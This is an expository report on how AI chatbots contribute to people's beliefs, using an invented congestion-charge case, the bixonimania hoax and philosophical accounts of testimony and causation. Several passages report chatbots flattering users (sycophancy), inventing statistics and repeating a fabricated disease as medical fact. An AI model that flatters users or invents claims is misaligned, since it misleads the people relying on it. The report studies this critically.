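# What it means for a belief to originate in an AI system

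## Four ways an AI system can contribute to a belief

People ask chatbots about politics, health, law and science, and form some of their beliefs because of the answers. Chatbots are programs that reply in ordinary language, and current ones run on large language models, which learn to write from very large amounts of text. It is often easy to see that a chatbot contributed to a belief, but much harder to decide whether the belief originated there. The chatbot may have made a claim that no person had made before. It may instead have passed on somebody's published opinion, presented familiar facts in a new way, or agreed with what the person already thought. These last three are a different kind of contribution from the first, however large they are.

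One invented case can illustrate all four ways. Ana lives in a city where the council proposes a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. She asks a chatbot about it and ends the conversation believing that the charge would do the city more harm than good. The conversation can go in four ways, and she ends up with the same belief each time.

### Claims and beliefs

Most philosophers treat belief as an attitude towards a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) describes a proposition as roughly whatever a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and its German translation therefore express the same proposition, and one person may believe a proposition that another doubts or fears. This report uses *claim* to mean a proposition that many people can state, repeat and believe, and *belief* to mean a particular person's state of holding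 a claim true, with some degree of confidence.

The claim that the charge would do more harm than good is the same no matter who accepts it, but Ana's belief in it has its own history. She may have come to believe it only this morning, even if the claim is years old. So where the claim first arose (its claim-level origin) can differ from what led Ana to accept it (the holder-level origin).

The mention of confidence matters because a belief can change without the person changing sides, as when Ana goes from 60 per cent sure to 90 per cent sure. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 304 people that measured both kinds of change. It recorded whether each participant switched stance after reading an AI response and, separately, how far their conviction moved towards or away from the AI's position. Counting only the switches would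 have missed everyone who kept their stance but became surer of it.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjust the weights when its output is wrong, until it can continue almost any text plausibly. This takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Much of the text comes from people, but not all of it. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026), the training data included synthetic text, which other models had written, as well as public web pages and both public and private datasets. In post-training, developers then train the model further on chosen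 examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may depend on which answer people prefer or, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct.

When Ana types her question, the model computes which continuations of the text are likely, produces a short piece, and repeats the step with that piece added, rather than fetching a stored page. Its weights hold patterns learned from its training text, without labels for where each pattern came from. Some systems write out intermediate reasoning before the answer. Many also have a search tool, which is software outside the model that retrieves web pages and gives it their text along with the question. A reader can then compare the answer with those pages. With or without search, the output can include things that no document contains. The *International AI Safety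 Report 2026* notes that even systems that do well on complex tasks sometimes generate citations, biographies or facts that do not exist, which researchers call hallucination.

### Ana's four conversations

In version one, the answer says that in cities with such a charge, 23 per cent of small shops near the boundary closed within a year. Nobody had ever stated that figure, and the model produced it while writing. This is *origination*, which means introducing a claim that the system did not take over from any earlier statement of it. An originated claim can be true or false. A made-up statistic will probably be false, but a system that worked out a correct result nobody had stated would also have originated a claim. Even if a consultant had once written the same 23 per cent in a memo, the system would still have originated the claim, provided that nothing in its output derived from that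 memo.

Version two is an example of *framing*, which means presenting content already available in a way that changes which considerations carry weight. The answer describes the charge as "a tax on commuters". This gives Ana no new facts, because she already knows that drivers would pay, that the council would spend the money on buses, and that most people who drive in at rush hour are going to work. But she had been thinking mainly about air quality, and now she thinks about fairness to people who have to get to their jobs.

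An AI system can also frame material more evenly than its source did, so framing should not be assumed to be bad, despite the word's negative connotations. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared news articles with AI summaries of them. Among articles about guns, 36 per cent of left-leaning ones and 28 per cent of right-leaning ones got summaries closer to neutral. In the other direction, 9 per cent of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets got right-leaning summaries, and 6 per cent of neutral articles from left-leaning outlets got left-leaning ones. Both kinds of shift count as framing in the sense used here if they change what a reader weighs.

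In version three, six local groups have published positions on the charge, and the chatbot's answer presents one of them, the retailers' association's case against it. Ana has never heard the argument and finds it convincing. *Selection* is presenting some existing human views and not others, and the simplest case is passing on a single existing claim. Ana may owe her belief wholly to the chatbot, even though the claim came from the retailers.

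Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on publicly debated health topics. The pages had either no AI summary, one that dwelt on benefits, or one that dwelt on harms. Attitudes moved in the direction of the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation either way, but only the harm summaries clearly shifted what people intended to do and which policies they supported. It is hard to attribute these effects to selection alone, because a summary that dwells on harms also changes what a reader weighs, and the experiment did not separate the two. Still, the experiment shows that a one-sided choice of material can move opinion during a single look at a search page.

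In version four, Ana already thinks the charge is a bad idea. The AI system tells her that her doubts are reasonable and that many thoughtful residents share them. She leaves with the same belief and more confidence in it. *Reinforcement* is raising or sustaining confidence in something the person already believed. Chatbots are prone to it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda on chatbot design, cites a finding that sycophantic chatbots (ones that tend to agree with the user) validate people's opinions almost 50 per cent more than other people do when judging the same situation, and that users trust and prefer them. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards agreement if the people who compare answers during training favour the agreeable one.

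### Several contributions in one reply

A single reply can contribute to a belief in all four ways. Suppose that Ana, already sceptical, gets this reply: "You are right to be wary. This is a tax on commuters. The retailers' association expects it to empty the high street, and in comparable cities 23 per cent of small shops near the boundary closed within a year." The first sentence reinforces her scepticism, the second frames the issue, and the third passes on one of six published positions and adds a figure that the system originated. It is therefore unhelpful to ask whether the reply as a whole originated Ana's belief, because even within the third sentence the forecast came from the retailers' association and the figure came from the system.

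The overlap comes partly from the definitions, because origination and selection depend on how the output relates to what people had said before, while reinforcement depends on how it relates to the person reading it. If Ana's neighbour Ben, who supports the charge, received the same reply, the figure would be just as new and the retailers' position just as selective, but he would have no belief against the charge for the reply to strengthen. It might even strengthen his support. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) put 336 people in conversation with chatbots that argued from a political stance. The chatbots shifted attitudes, and people with moderate views seemed the easiest to convince, while some with more extreme views appeared to hold those views more strongly when the chatbot disagreed with them. That last observation is exploratory,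 but if it holds up, a system can reinforce a belief by arguing against it.

For some purposes, a broader notion is enough. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, ask when people hand over forming their beliefs to an AI system. Their first condition is that the system's "framing, synthesis, or recommendation" of a claim must play a non-trivial causal role in the person's adopting it, as opposed to the person merely retrieving information through the system. Ana could meet that condition in any of the first three conversations. The condition therefore identifies beliefs that depend on an AI system, whether the claim came from the system or from a trade association.

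### Small additions, large effects

The experiments give little support to the assumption that an AI system affects a belief more when it adds more. If that assumption held, origination would have the largest effect of the four and reinforcement the smallest.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a person who has a hypothesis, *h\**, and asks a chatbot for more evidence. An unbiased source would supply examples from p(d | true process), the distribution that the world follows. A sycophantic one supplies examples from p(d | *h\**), the distribution that would hold if the person were right. Someone who takes these examples for independent evidence grows more confident in *h\** with every round, even though the examples carry no information about the world beyond the hypothesis that prompted them. Averaged over many such people, the probability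 of each hypothesis is the same after the exchange as before.

They then had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, received another set from a chatbot, and revised their guess. With an unmodified chatbot, 5.9 per cent found the rule, and confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. With random sets of even numbers, 29.5 per cent found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. The chatbot's larger effect was to preserve confidence that random examples would have sharply reduced. It did this without giving any false examples, since every set in the comparison fitted the true rule. A number puzzle is very different from a congestion charge, on which Ana would have other evidence and stronger feelings.

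Invention may add less persuasive force than one would expect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. The number of checkable factual claims in the conversation best predicted a change of opinion, with each extra claim associated with about 0.3 percentage points more movement. In one arm of the study, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, but persuasion did not rise significantly. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, and some inaccurate claims may be old errors the model repeated rather than new ones. Still, the result is consistent with *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues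 (2026) later found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive impact. For Ana, a true figure from the retailers' leaflet might have been as persuasive as the invented 23 per cent.

Framing can also change which considerations matter to readers without changing their conclusion. In one experiment in *Lost Before Translation* (2026), participants read a text on whether a university should host a controversial speaker, either in its original form or after it had passed through a long chain of AI systems. Both versions contained the same arguments. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the original's balance at 6.46 and the AI version's at 4.46, and those who read the AI version considered safety concerns more important. Support for hosting the speaker hardly differed (4.84 against 4.71, well within chance).

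### What depends on the verdict

Credit for a claim belongs to its originator. If an AI system introduced a correct and useful claim, it would be odd to credit the people whose writing it was trained on as though they had made that claim. If the system only passed on the retailers' argument, the retailers deserve the credit.

The way to correct an error also differs in each case. An invented statistic has no source to retract, so the developer and anyone who has repeated the number have to correct it. With a one-sided selection, every sentence may be accurate, and Ana needs to see the other five positions. An agreeable answer may contain nothing to retract and still leave someone more confident than the evidence justifies. Liability is a related problem, because a company that supplied a false figure is not obviously answerable for the same thing as a company that relayed someone else's.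 Guingrich and colleagues list as an open question who bears responsibility as such beliefs spread (users, designers, deployers or institutions).

Estimates of how far AI shapes public opinion depend on when the effect is measured. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the average effect of a conversation with an AI system was 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards and 1.9 points five to ten months later. The estimates also depend on what the conversation replaced. Hackenburg and colleagues make that point about whether AI persuasion leaves citizens better informed, and it also applies to counting how many people got a belief from AI. A survey might find that a third of Ana's city got its view of the charge from a chatbot. If most of those residents would otherwise have read the retailers' leaflet and come to the same view, the chatbot's effect on the city's opinion is much smaller than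 a third.

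## Deciding which belief is being traced, and whose

Anyone asking whether a belief came from a chatbot first has to write the belief as a full sentence and say who holds it and since when. "Chatbots made people believe in a disease that does not exist" doesn't specify what people believe about the disease, which people believe it, or when they began to believe it.

The time matters because a person's reasons can change while the belief stays the same. Suppose that in March Ana accepts the retailers' forecast about the congestion charge because a chatbot passed it on to her. In June, having forgotten the chatbot, she reads the association's full report. The chatbot led her to the belief, but the report now sustains it, so the answer to "Where did Ana get this?" depends on which month the question is about.

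### Two levels of origin

The claim-level origin of a belief is where the chain of transmission behind it begins, and the holder-level origin is what brought this particular holder to believe the claim. Each can be a person or an AI system, so there are four combinations.

| Where the claim arose | What brought the holder to believe it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | Ana reads the retailers' leaflet and finds its forecast convincing. |
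| Human | AI | A chatbot passes the forecast on to Ana, who had never heard it. |
| AI | AI | A chatbot makes up the figure of 23 per cent, and Ana believes it. |
| AI | Human | Ana repeats the figure to Ben, who believes it because he trusts her. |

Ben's case is the easiest to overlook. He may never have used a chatbot, and if asked in a survey where he got the figure, he would truthfully answer "from a neighbour". Such a survey measures only holder-level origin, so it misses everyone who picked up an AI system's invention from another person and counts people who got a trade association's argument through a chatbot.

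### Bixonimania

A recent experiment shows how far apart the two levels can be. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye disease called bixonimania. She told Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show her students, most of them in medicine or psychology, how text gets from the web into a language model. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that go online before peer review), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

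The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on 26 April under the names of four invented authors, Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". The paper describes a rare disorder that turns the eyelids pink, may be linked to blue light, and affects roughly 1 in 90,000 people. It reports a computer model that detects the disorder with 92 per cent accuracy, then states in the next sentence that "this entire paper is made up". It credits its funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation and thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. It also gives the wavelengths of its "blue light" as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red.

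The chatbots repeated the claim anyway. In April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as an intriguing and relatively rare condition, Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted it. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that when she described only her symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

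She traces the claim's route mainly through Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages that developers use as training text. That route seems too slow to explain answers given within weeks of the first blog posts, because pre-training alone takes weeks or months. Live web search, which she also mentions, is a more likely route for the April answers. The claim-level verdict is the same for both routes, since both start from text that her team put online.

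In November 2024 the peer-reviewed journal Cureus published Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, or periorbital melanosis (POM). In their discussion, the researchers call bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cite a source for it. Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026. According to the notice, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2026), *Retraction*, the editors lost confidence in the work's accuracy and provenance because it had three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and the three researchers disagree with the decision.

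The claim-level origin of bixonimania is human and unusually well documented. Its inventors have explained what they did, whereas some nonsense terms in the scientific literature have no known author. A user who believes in the disease because they first heard of it from Copilot has a belief whose holder-level origin is an AI, even though Copilot only selected an existing claim.

The holder-level origin of the three dermatologists' belief is unknown. They may have found the preprint through a search engine, a colleague or a chatbot, and their article does not show which. Osmanovic Thunström regards such citations as a sign that academics rely on AI tools without reading the sources. That is plausible, but people also copied references they had not read long before chatbots existed. The three may not even have held the belief with any conviction, because one sentence in a discussion section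 is weak evidence of what its writers think.

She also believes that the article made the language models treat the disease as more credible, since a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. If so, someone who asked a chatbot in 2025 may have received a claim that had passed from her team to the web, into a journal, and then into the chatbot's answer. The claim-level origin is still her team, but the longer chain makes it harder to find, because a user who checked the chatbot's answer might have stopped at the journal article.

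### How precisely to state the claim

The verdict also depends on how specific the claim is. Researchers had studied the effect of blue light on skin colour before the bixonimania hoax. In *Impact of blue light on skin pigmentation in patients with melasma*, for example, blue light caused a two-week change in the pigmentation of both healthy women and patients with melasma, a condition that causes dark patches on the face. If a chatbot leaves someone believing only that blue light can affect the skin, the claim they believe is older than the hoax. If they also believe that a disorder named bixonimania turns the eyelids of 1 in 90,000 people pink, they believe a claim that Osmanovic Thunström's team introduced in 2024.

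The retracted article contains both. Banchhor and colleagues found in their own data that patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. A reader who concludes that heavy screen use goes with darker circles is relying on the patients' data, whatever they are worth after the retraction, and not on the hoax.

Specifying a belief in more detail can also move its origin from a person to the system. Consider the user who tells a chatbot about her sore eyes and long evenings at a screen, and whom it persuades that she has bixonimania. The claim that the disease exists came from the team in Gothenburg, but the claim that *she* has it came from the chatbot, which combined the team's invention with her description to say something nobody had said before. So one conversation can leave her with two beliefs that have different claim-level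 origins.

The origin of the preprint's text is similarly uncertain. One of its references points to a blog account named "gptmanuscript". The name may refer only to the target of the experiment, but it could also mean that a language model drafted some of the text. In that case, the model might have made up the figure of 1 in 90,000. The disease would still be the team's invention, because they thought of it and chose to publish it.

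The more detail a claim includes, the more likely an output is to count as new, so anyone who wants a particular verdict can get it by choosing the description afterwards. An investigator can prevent this by fixing the wording before looking for the origin, and by basing it on what the holder accepts. If the user would be just as convinced had the preprint given a figure of 1 in 50,000, the exact figure is not part of the belief that matters, and the investigator can set its origin aside. But if she is repeating the figure to friends, the investigator should trace it separately.

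### Earlier statements that played no part

An earlier statement of a belief is its origin only if a chain of transmission connects the two. If someone now found an office newsletter from 1994 that warned of pink eyelids from computer monitors, it would predate the preprints. But it would not be the origin of what Copilot's users believed if neither Osmanovic Thunström's team nor anyone whose words reached the team had seen it.

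Newton and Leibniz independently developed the calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. The sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in 1961 that such independent discoveries, which he called multiples, are the normal pattern in science. Even when a claim has two originators, one person's belief in it may trace back to only one of them. If a student learned the calculus in a tradition that goes back to Leibniz, the claim-level origin of the student's belief is Leibniz, even though Newton had his version first.

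The same holds when one of the two is a machine. If a consultant had written the 23 per cent figure in an old memo, the consultant would have priority because the memo came first, but Ana's belief would still have its claim-level origin in the chatbot. Influence on a language model is harder to rule out than influence on a person, because the model may have learned from almost anything online. An earlier statement is therefore a reason to look for a link, but it does not establish one.

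### Belief offloading

Guingrich and colleagues treat "belief offloading" as a special case of cognitive offloading, the everyday practice of letting a notebook or a phone do some of one's thinking. For a claim *p*, a person S and a system O, they set three conditions:

- **Dependence.** O's framing, synthesis or recommendation of *p* is a non-trivial cause of S's accepting it.
- **Action.** S goes on to endorse *p*, reason from it or act on it.
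- **Persistence.** S's later reasoning and actions stay in line with what O said about *p*, even after the conversation is over.

In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer starts shopping there regularly, and in time other people see the newcomer as one of a "posh" set, and the newcomer does too. The newcomer's own beliefs might have led to Aldi, a cheaper supermarket, instead. In the contrasting case, a user asks for good prices and quality, reads a comparison of the two shops and picks Aldi. That user has offloaded the search but not the belief. They also distinguish offloading from *delegation*, in which a person leaves the research to the system but keeps the final say.

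As Ana's conversations showed, the dependence condition does not separate origination from framing or recommendation. A newcomer would meet the condition whether the chatbot sent them to an invented shop or to Waitrose.

Their commentary on the condition is narrower than the condition itself. They write that the system "does not merely transmit a belief held elsewhere" but generates, synthesises or frames *p* in a way that S would not have managed independently. Read strictly, this would exclude a user who asked Gemini what bixonimania was and got the preprint's claim back. It still would not isolate origination, because framing *p* would be enough. It also compares the system's contribution with what S could have produced alone, not with what other people had already said, and few users would have thought of bixonimania by themselves.

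Reinforcement also fits the dependence condition badly. Guingrich and colleagues define offloading as using outside resources to form, maintain or revise a belief, but the condition covers only *adopting* one. When a chatbot tells Ana, who is already sceptical, that her doubts are reasonable, it helps maintain her belief. This counts as offloading under the definition but doesn't meet the dependence condition, because she adopts no new belief.

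The other two conditions, action and persistence, concern what happens after the belief has formed, so they have no bearing on where it came from. A person who believed in bixonimania for one afternoon got the belief from the same place as a person who still believes in it a year later. But these conditions do help establish whether there is a belief to trace. Someone who reads a chatbot's sentence about blue light may simply have noticed it, whereas someone who buys blue-light glasses and still wears them months later very probably believes it. Whether persistence is required is less clear, because Guingrich and colleagues present all three conditions as necessary but then allow that a case may already qualify on dependence and action alone.

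### Whether a chatbot is a source

People often call a chatbot the source of a belief, as they might a friend or a thermometer. In philosophers' accounts, a belief from a friend rests on *testimony*, and one from a thermometer rests on reading an *instrument*. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, argues that beliefs from conversational AI fit neither account.

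Freiman summarises the mainstream view of testimony as requiring that a speaker intend to convey the claim, be answerable for its truth, and be able to betray the hearer's trust, not merely malfunction. He holds that chatbots meet none of these requirements. The instrument account, on the other hand, covers too little of what chatbots do. It is about signs, such as the height of a column of mercury, and whether the device producing them is reliable. A chatbot produces sentences, which a reader can dispute one by one or pass on.

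The requirement of intention is the weakest part of the case against testimony. Freiman himself points out that philosophers accept a dead writer's private diary as testimony, although the writer never meant anyone to read it. Responsibility and trust are stronger grounds for excluding chatbots. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) also finds fault with both categories, but proposes classifying the beliefs without focusing on the properties of the AI. That would suit the holder-level question, since two people can rely on the same answer in different ways.

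Freiman proposes a new category, *AI-testimony*. To qualify, an output must express a proposition, an AI must generate and deliver it with no other person directly involved, and receiving it must feel like hearing from a human. When a phone reads out a text message from Freiman's brother, the testimony is the brother's. When a virtual assistant uses World Health Organization data to report how many doses of Covid vaccine have been given worldwide, the report is AI-testimony because no person thought of that particular sentence.

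The vaccine example shows that AI-testimony can convey a human claim, since the assistant composed the sentence but the number came from the health agency. Gemini likewise used its own words to describe bixonimania, which the Gothenburg team had invented. (Freiman's full definition requires the claim to be true because it concerns knowledge, but his conditions on the output also apply to false claims.) A reader who knows that a machine composed the words therefore cannot infer from this where the claim originated.

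A chatbot can be the causal source of a belief, at either level, without vouching for it as a witness would. Freiman would look for responsibility among the people and institutions behind the system, and he leaves open how to divide it among so many. In the case of bixonimania, they include the researchers who planted the claim, the companies whose chatbots repeated it as medical information, and the authors and reviewers who let it into a journal.

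## Choosing the notion of cause

Someone who has chosen which belief to trace must still decide what it would mean for a chatbot to have caused it. In simple cases the decision hardly matters. Suppose a chatbot tells Ana that retailers forecast the congestion charge will empty the high street. She believes the forecast, and would never have heard it otherwise. The chatbot's answer is then a cause of her belief on any of the usual accounts of causation. The accounts differ when something else would have convinced her if the chatbot hadn't, which must be common with claims already in circulation.

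A belief can have many causes. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) sets aside why people single out one factor as "the" cause and asks only what makes something one of the causes. Ana's trust in the chatbot and her decision to ask it are also causes of her belief. In this sense, "the chatbot caused it" means only that its answer was one of the causes.

### But-for dependence

The simplest account is the but-for test. One event is a *but-for cause* of another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. Lewis explained "would not have happened without" through possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. The claim is true if some world that lacks both events is more like the actual world than any world that lacks the first event but has the second. In practice, one imagines Monday evening unchanged up to the moment of the answer, removes the answer,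 and works out what would have followed.

In a variant of this example, Tuesday's newspaper carried the same forecast. If Ana had got no answer on Monday, she would have read the forecast there and believed it. Instead, she got an answer, felt she had heard enough about the charge, and skipped the article. On Wednesday she believes the forecast. This is *preemption*, in which one cause produces an outcome that a backup cause would otherwise have produced.

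The chatbot's answer is not a but-for cause of what Ana believes on Wednesday, because without it the newspaper would have convinced her. The newspaper is not a but-for cause either, because without it she would still have believed the chatbot. Under the but-for test, her belief therefore has no source, although she plainly got it from the chatbot.

One repair is to describe the outcome more exactly, since Ana's believing the forecast *on Monday night* does depend on the answer. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, object that this kind of repair can turn anything into a cause. If the description of an injury includes the victim's hat, the hat becomes necessary for that injury. They are right about details added only to get a wanted verdict, but sometimes there is an independent reason to care when a belief is held. If the city votes on the charge on Tuesday morning, before Ana would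 have seen the newspaper, then Monday night's belief is the one to explain, and the answer is a but-for cause of it. If the vote is a month away, there seems to be no reason to single out Monday night.

### Following what actually happened

Lewis's own solution was to define causation as a chain of but-for links. The first link holds because Ana would not have accepted the forecast on Monday night without the answer. The second link is between that acceptance and her belief on Wednesday. To test it, we imagine that the answer failed to convince her but keep everything that led up to that point. She has still had the conversation, so she still skips the article, and on Wednesday she does not believe the forecast. Both links hold, so by this definition the answer caused Wednesday's belief, even though she would have held that belief without it.

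This works only because Ana skipped the article. If she had also read the newspaper on Tuesday, it would have convinced her in the version where the chatbot failed to, and the second link would break. Wright and Puppe make the general point that Lewis's method fails when only the outcome itself stops the backup.

They favour the NESS test, which Wright named in 1985 and which develops an idea of the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. NESS stands for *necessary element of a sufficient set*. A condition is a cause if it was needed to complete some set of actual conditions that was together sufficient for the outcome. For Ana, such a set might contain these four:

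- The chatbot stated the forecast.
- Ana read the answer.
- She trusted the chatbot.
- She knew nothing that outweighed the forecast.

The other three conditions would not have been enough without the chatbot's statement, so the statement is a cause. The corresponding set for the newspaper is incomplete because Ana never read the article. Even if she had read it on Tuesday, the set would still have been incomplete, because she would already have believed the forecast. Wright and Puppe compare this to a fire that reaches a house after another fire has destroyed it, so there is no house left for it to burn.

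The weak point is the word "sufficient", because it relies on causal laws, and nobody knows any laws of belief that would show those four conditions were enough. Wright accepts that mental processes are much less predictable than most physical ones, and he offers a simpler test for decisions, in which a piece of information contributed if the person considered it and counted it in favour of the decision. An investigator can at least apply that test to Ana, if somebody can find out what she considered.

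A third approach writes the situation down as a small model. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the method, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. The model consists of variables and of equations that fix how each depends on the others. Ana's case needs five variables, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- *C*: the chatbot gives the forecast.
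- *N*: the newspaper prints it.
- *TC*: Ana takes the forecast from the chatbot. *TC* = *C*.
- *TN*: Ana takes it from the newspaper. *TN* = 1 if *N* = 1 and *TC* = 0.
- *B*: Ana believes it on Wednesday. *B* = 1 if *TC* = 1 or *TN* = 1.

In the actual course of events, all of these are 1 except *TN*, which is 0. Under Halpern's definition, *C* = 1 is a cause of *B* = 1 if changing *C* would change *B* while some of the other variables are held at their actual values. (A further clause removes unnecessary parts from a cause that has several.) Ana did not take the forecast from the newspaper, so we can hold *TN* at 0. Setting *C* to 0 then makes *TC* and *B* 0, so the chatbot's answer is a cause. The newspaper is not a cause, because setting *N* to 0 leaves *TC* at 1, and *B* stays at 1 whichever variables are held. Halpern uses the same argument for two children who throw rocks at a bottle,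 where one rock gets there first.

The method depends on having *TC* and *TN* in the model, because with only *C*, *N* and *B* the chatbot and the newspaper would be interchangeable. The investigator therefore needs evidence of where Ana took the forecast from, such as a chat log or her own account, and no definition of causation can replace it. Given that evidence, the choice between NESS and a structural model may matter little. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) gives conditions under which a NESS-style test and an earlier version of the Halpern-Pearl definition agree, and those conditions held in all the examples he and Pearl had considered.

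### The chatbot and the neighbour

Suppose instead that there is no newspaper. On Monday evening Ana reads the chatbot's answer, then hears the same forecast from her neighbour Marta, and only then makes up her mind. Either source alone would have convinced her. This is *overdetermination*, and it differs from the newspaper case because both sources reached her before she formed the belief.

Neither source is a but-for cause, and Lewis's chains do not help, because neither source cut the other off. Lewis set such symmetrical cases aside in 1973 because he had no firm opinions about them. Wright and Puppe reply that almost everyone else firmly believes each source is a cause. The NESS test gives that result, because the chatbot's answer and Marta's remark each belong to a sufficient set that does not contain the other.

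Under Halpern's definition, the chatbot's answer and Marta's remark together cause Ana's belief, and each is *part of a cause*. If only the chatbot's answer changes, Marta's remark keeps its actual value and Ana still believes the forecast, so both have to change before the belief goes away. But one can add variables for whether the belief came from the chatbot alone, from Marta alone, or from both. In fact it came from both, so the two "alone" variables are 0. If they are held at 0 and the chatbot's answer is removed, the belief disappears, so the answer is now a full cause. Halpern regards this as a virtue of the definition, since someone who includes the mechanism in the model presumably cares about it.

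With beliefs there is often a good reason to care. If one telling would have left Ana 70 per cent sure and two leave her 85 per cent sure, the chatbot's answer is an ordinary but-for cause of the additional confidence, even though it is not a but-for cause of her believing the forecast at all. (Whether her belief can be divided between the two sources is a separate problem.)

Wright and Puppe disagree about cases where one condition would have been enough on its own and another would not. Say a motion needs 20 votes, and one shareholder casts 20 in favour and another casts 10. Wright counts the smaller block as a cause too, because it forms a sufficient set with 10 of the votes in the larger block. Puppe refuses to divide up an actual condition in this way. If the chatbot's answer would have convinced Ana on its own but Marta's remark would not, Wright would call the remark a cause and Puppe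 would not. Wright's view fits the way people talk about reasons, since Ana did count the remark in favour. But it is permissive, since an AI system could be a cause of a great many beliefs without having been needed for any of them.

### Alternatives, probabilities and irrelevant detail

The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer includes the alternatives in the causal claim. Weber and De Bal quote his definition, which gives causation four terms: "c rather than C\* causes e rather than E\*", where C\* and E\* are sets of events that might have happened instead. An example from Hitchcock's *Of Humean Bondage* (2003) shows why this helps. Susan steals a bicycle and gets arrested. Stealing the bicycle rather than buying it caused her arrest, but stealing a bicycle rather than a pair of skis did not.

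In the newspaper case, the statement "the chatbot made no difference" is incomplete unless it specifies what the chatbot might have done instead. Giving the forecast rather than no answer did not cause Ana to believe it on Wednesday. Giving the forecast rather than a convincing rebuttal did, because after a rebuttal she would also have skipped the article and would have gone on doubting the forecast.

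On probabilistic accounts, a cause raises the probability of its effect when other relevant causes K are held fixed: P(e | c, K) > P(e | not-c, K). Suppose Ana trusts her newspaper more than the chatbot. The article would have convinced her with probability 0.9. The chatbot's answer convinces her with probability 0.6, and she skips the article whether or not it convinces her. The answer then *lowers* the probability that she believes the forecast on Wednesday from 0.9 to 0.6, even though it was what convinced her. Hitchcock discusses a golf ball that is rolling towards the hole when a squirrel kicks it away. The ball bounces off a rock and goes in. People readily agree that the kick was part of the story, but many hesitate to say it caused the ball to go in.

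He also offers a way to make both claims without contradiction. Birth control pills can cause blood clots directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which carries its own risk of clots, so they lower the overall risk for some women. For these women, the pills have a harmful *component effect* through the direct route, but their *net effect* over all routes is protective. Likewise, the chatbot's answer made Ana's belief more likely by persuading her and less likely by keeping her from the newspaper, and its net effect was to lower the belief's probability.

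The last refinement is about how much detail to include in the cause. Stephen Yablo introduced the idea of proportionality in 1992, and *Proportionality* (2021) presents his example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets. She pecks at a scarlet one. Yablo holds that the target's red colour, not its scarlet colour, caused her to peck, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red.

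If Ana would have believed the forecast from any source she trusted, the proportional cause of her belief is that she read it in a trusted source. The fact that the source was a chatbot is more specific than necessary, like the scarlet in Yablo's example. If she believed it because she thinks a machine has no stake in local politics, the description of the cause should mention the chatbot. This distinction helps in finding out whether people believe things *because* an AI system produced them. But it would be odd to follow Yablo's stronger claim and deny that the chatbot's answer caused her belief in the first case. Proportionality seems better suited to choosing how to describe a cause than to deciding whether something was a cause.

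### Transmission of content

None of these notions requires the belief to resemble its cause. Ana might read a chatbot's absurd answer and conclude that chatbots are unreliable. The answer caused her belief, but she did not get its content from the answer. *Transmission* occurs when someone adopts a claim from an output that contains it.

The closest philosophical account is the process theory of causation. In Wesley Salmon's version, as Hitchcock summarises it, genuine causal processes can carry a mark from one place to another, unlike shadows or moving spots of light. For claims, an unusual word or number can serve as the mark. For example, anyone who believes in bixonimania under that name almost certainly got the belief, directly or indirectly, from the team in Gothenburg.

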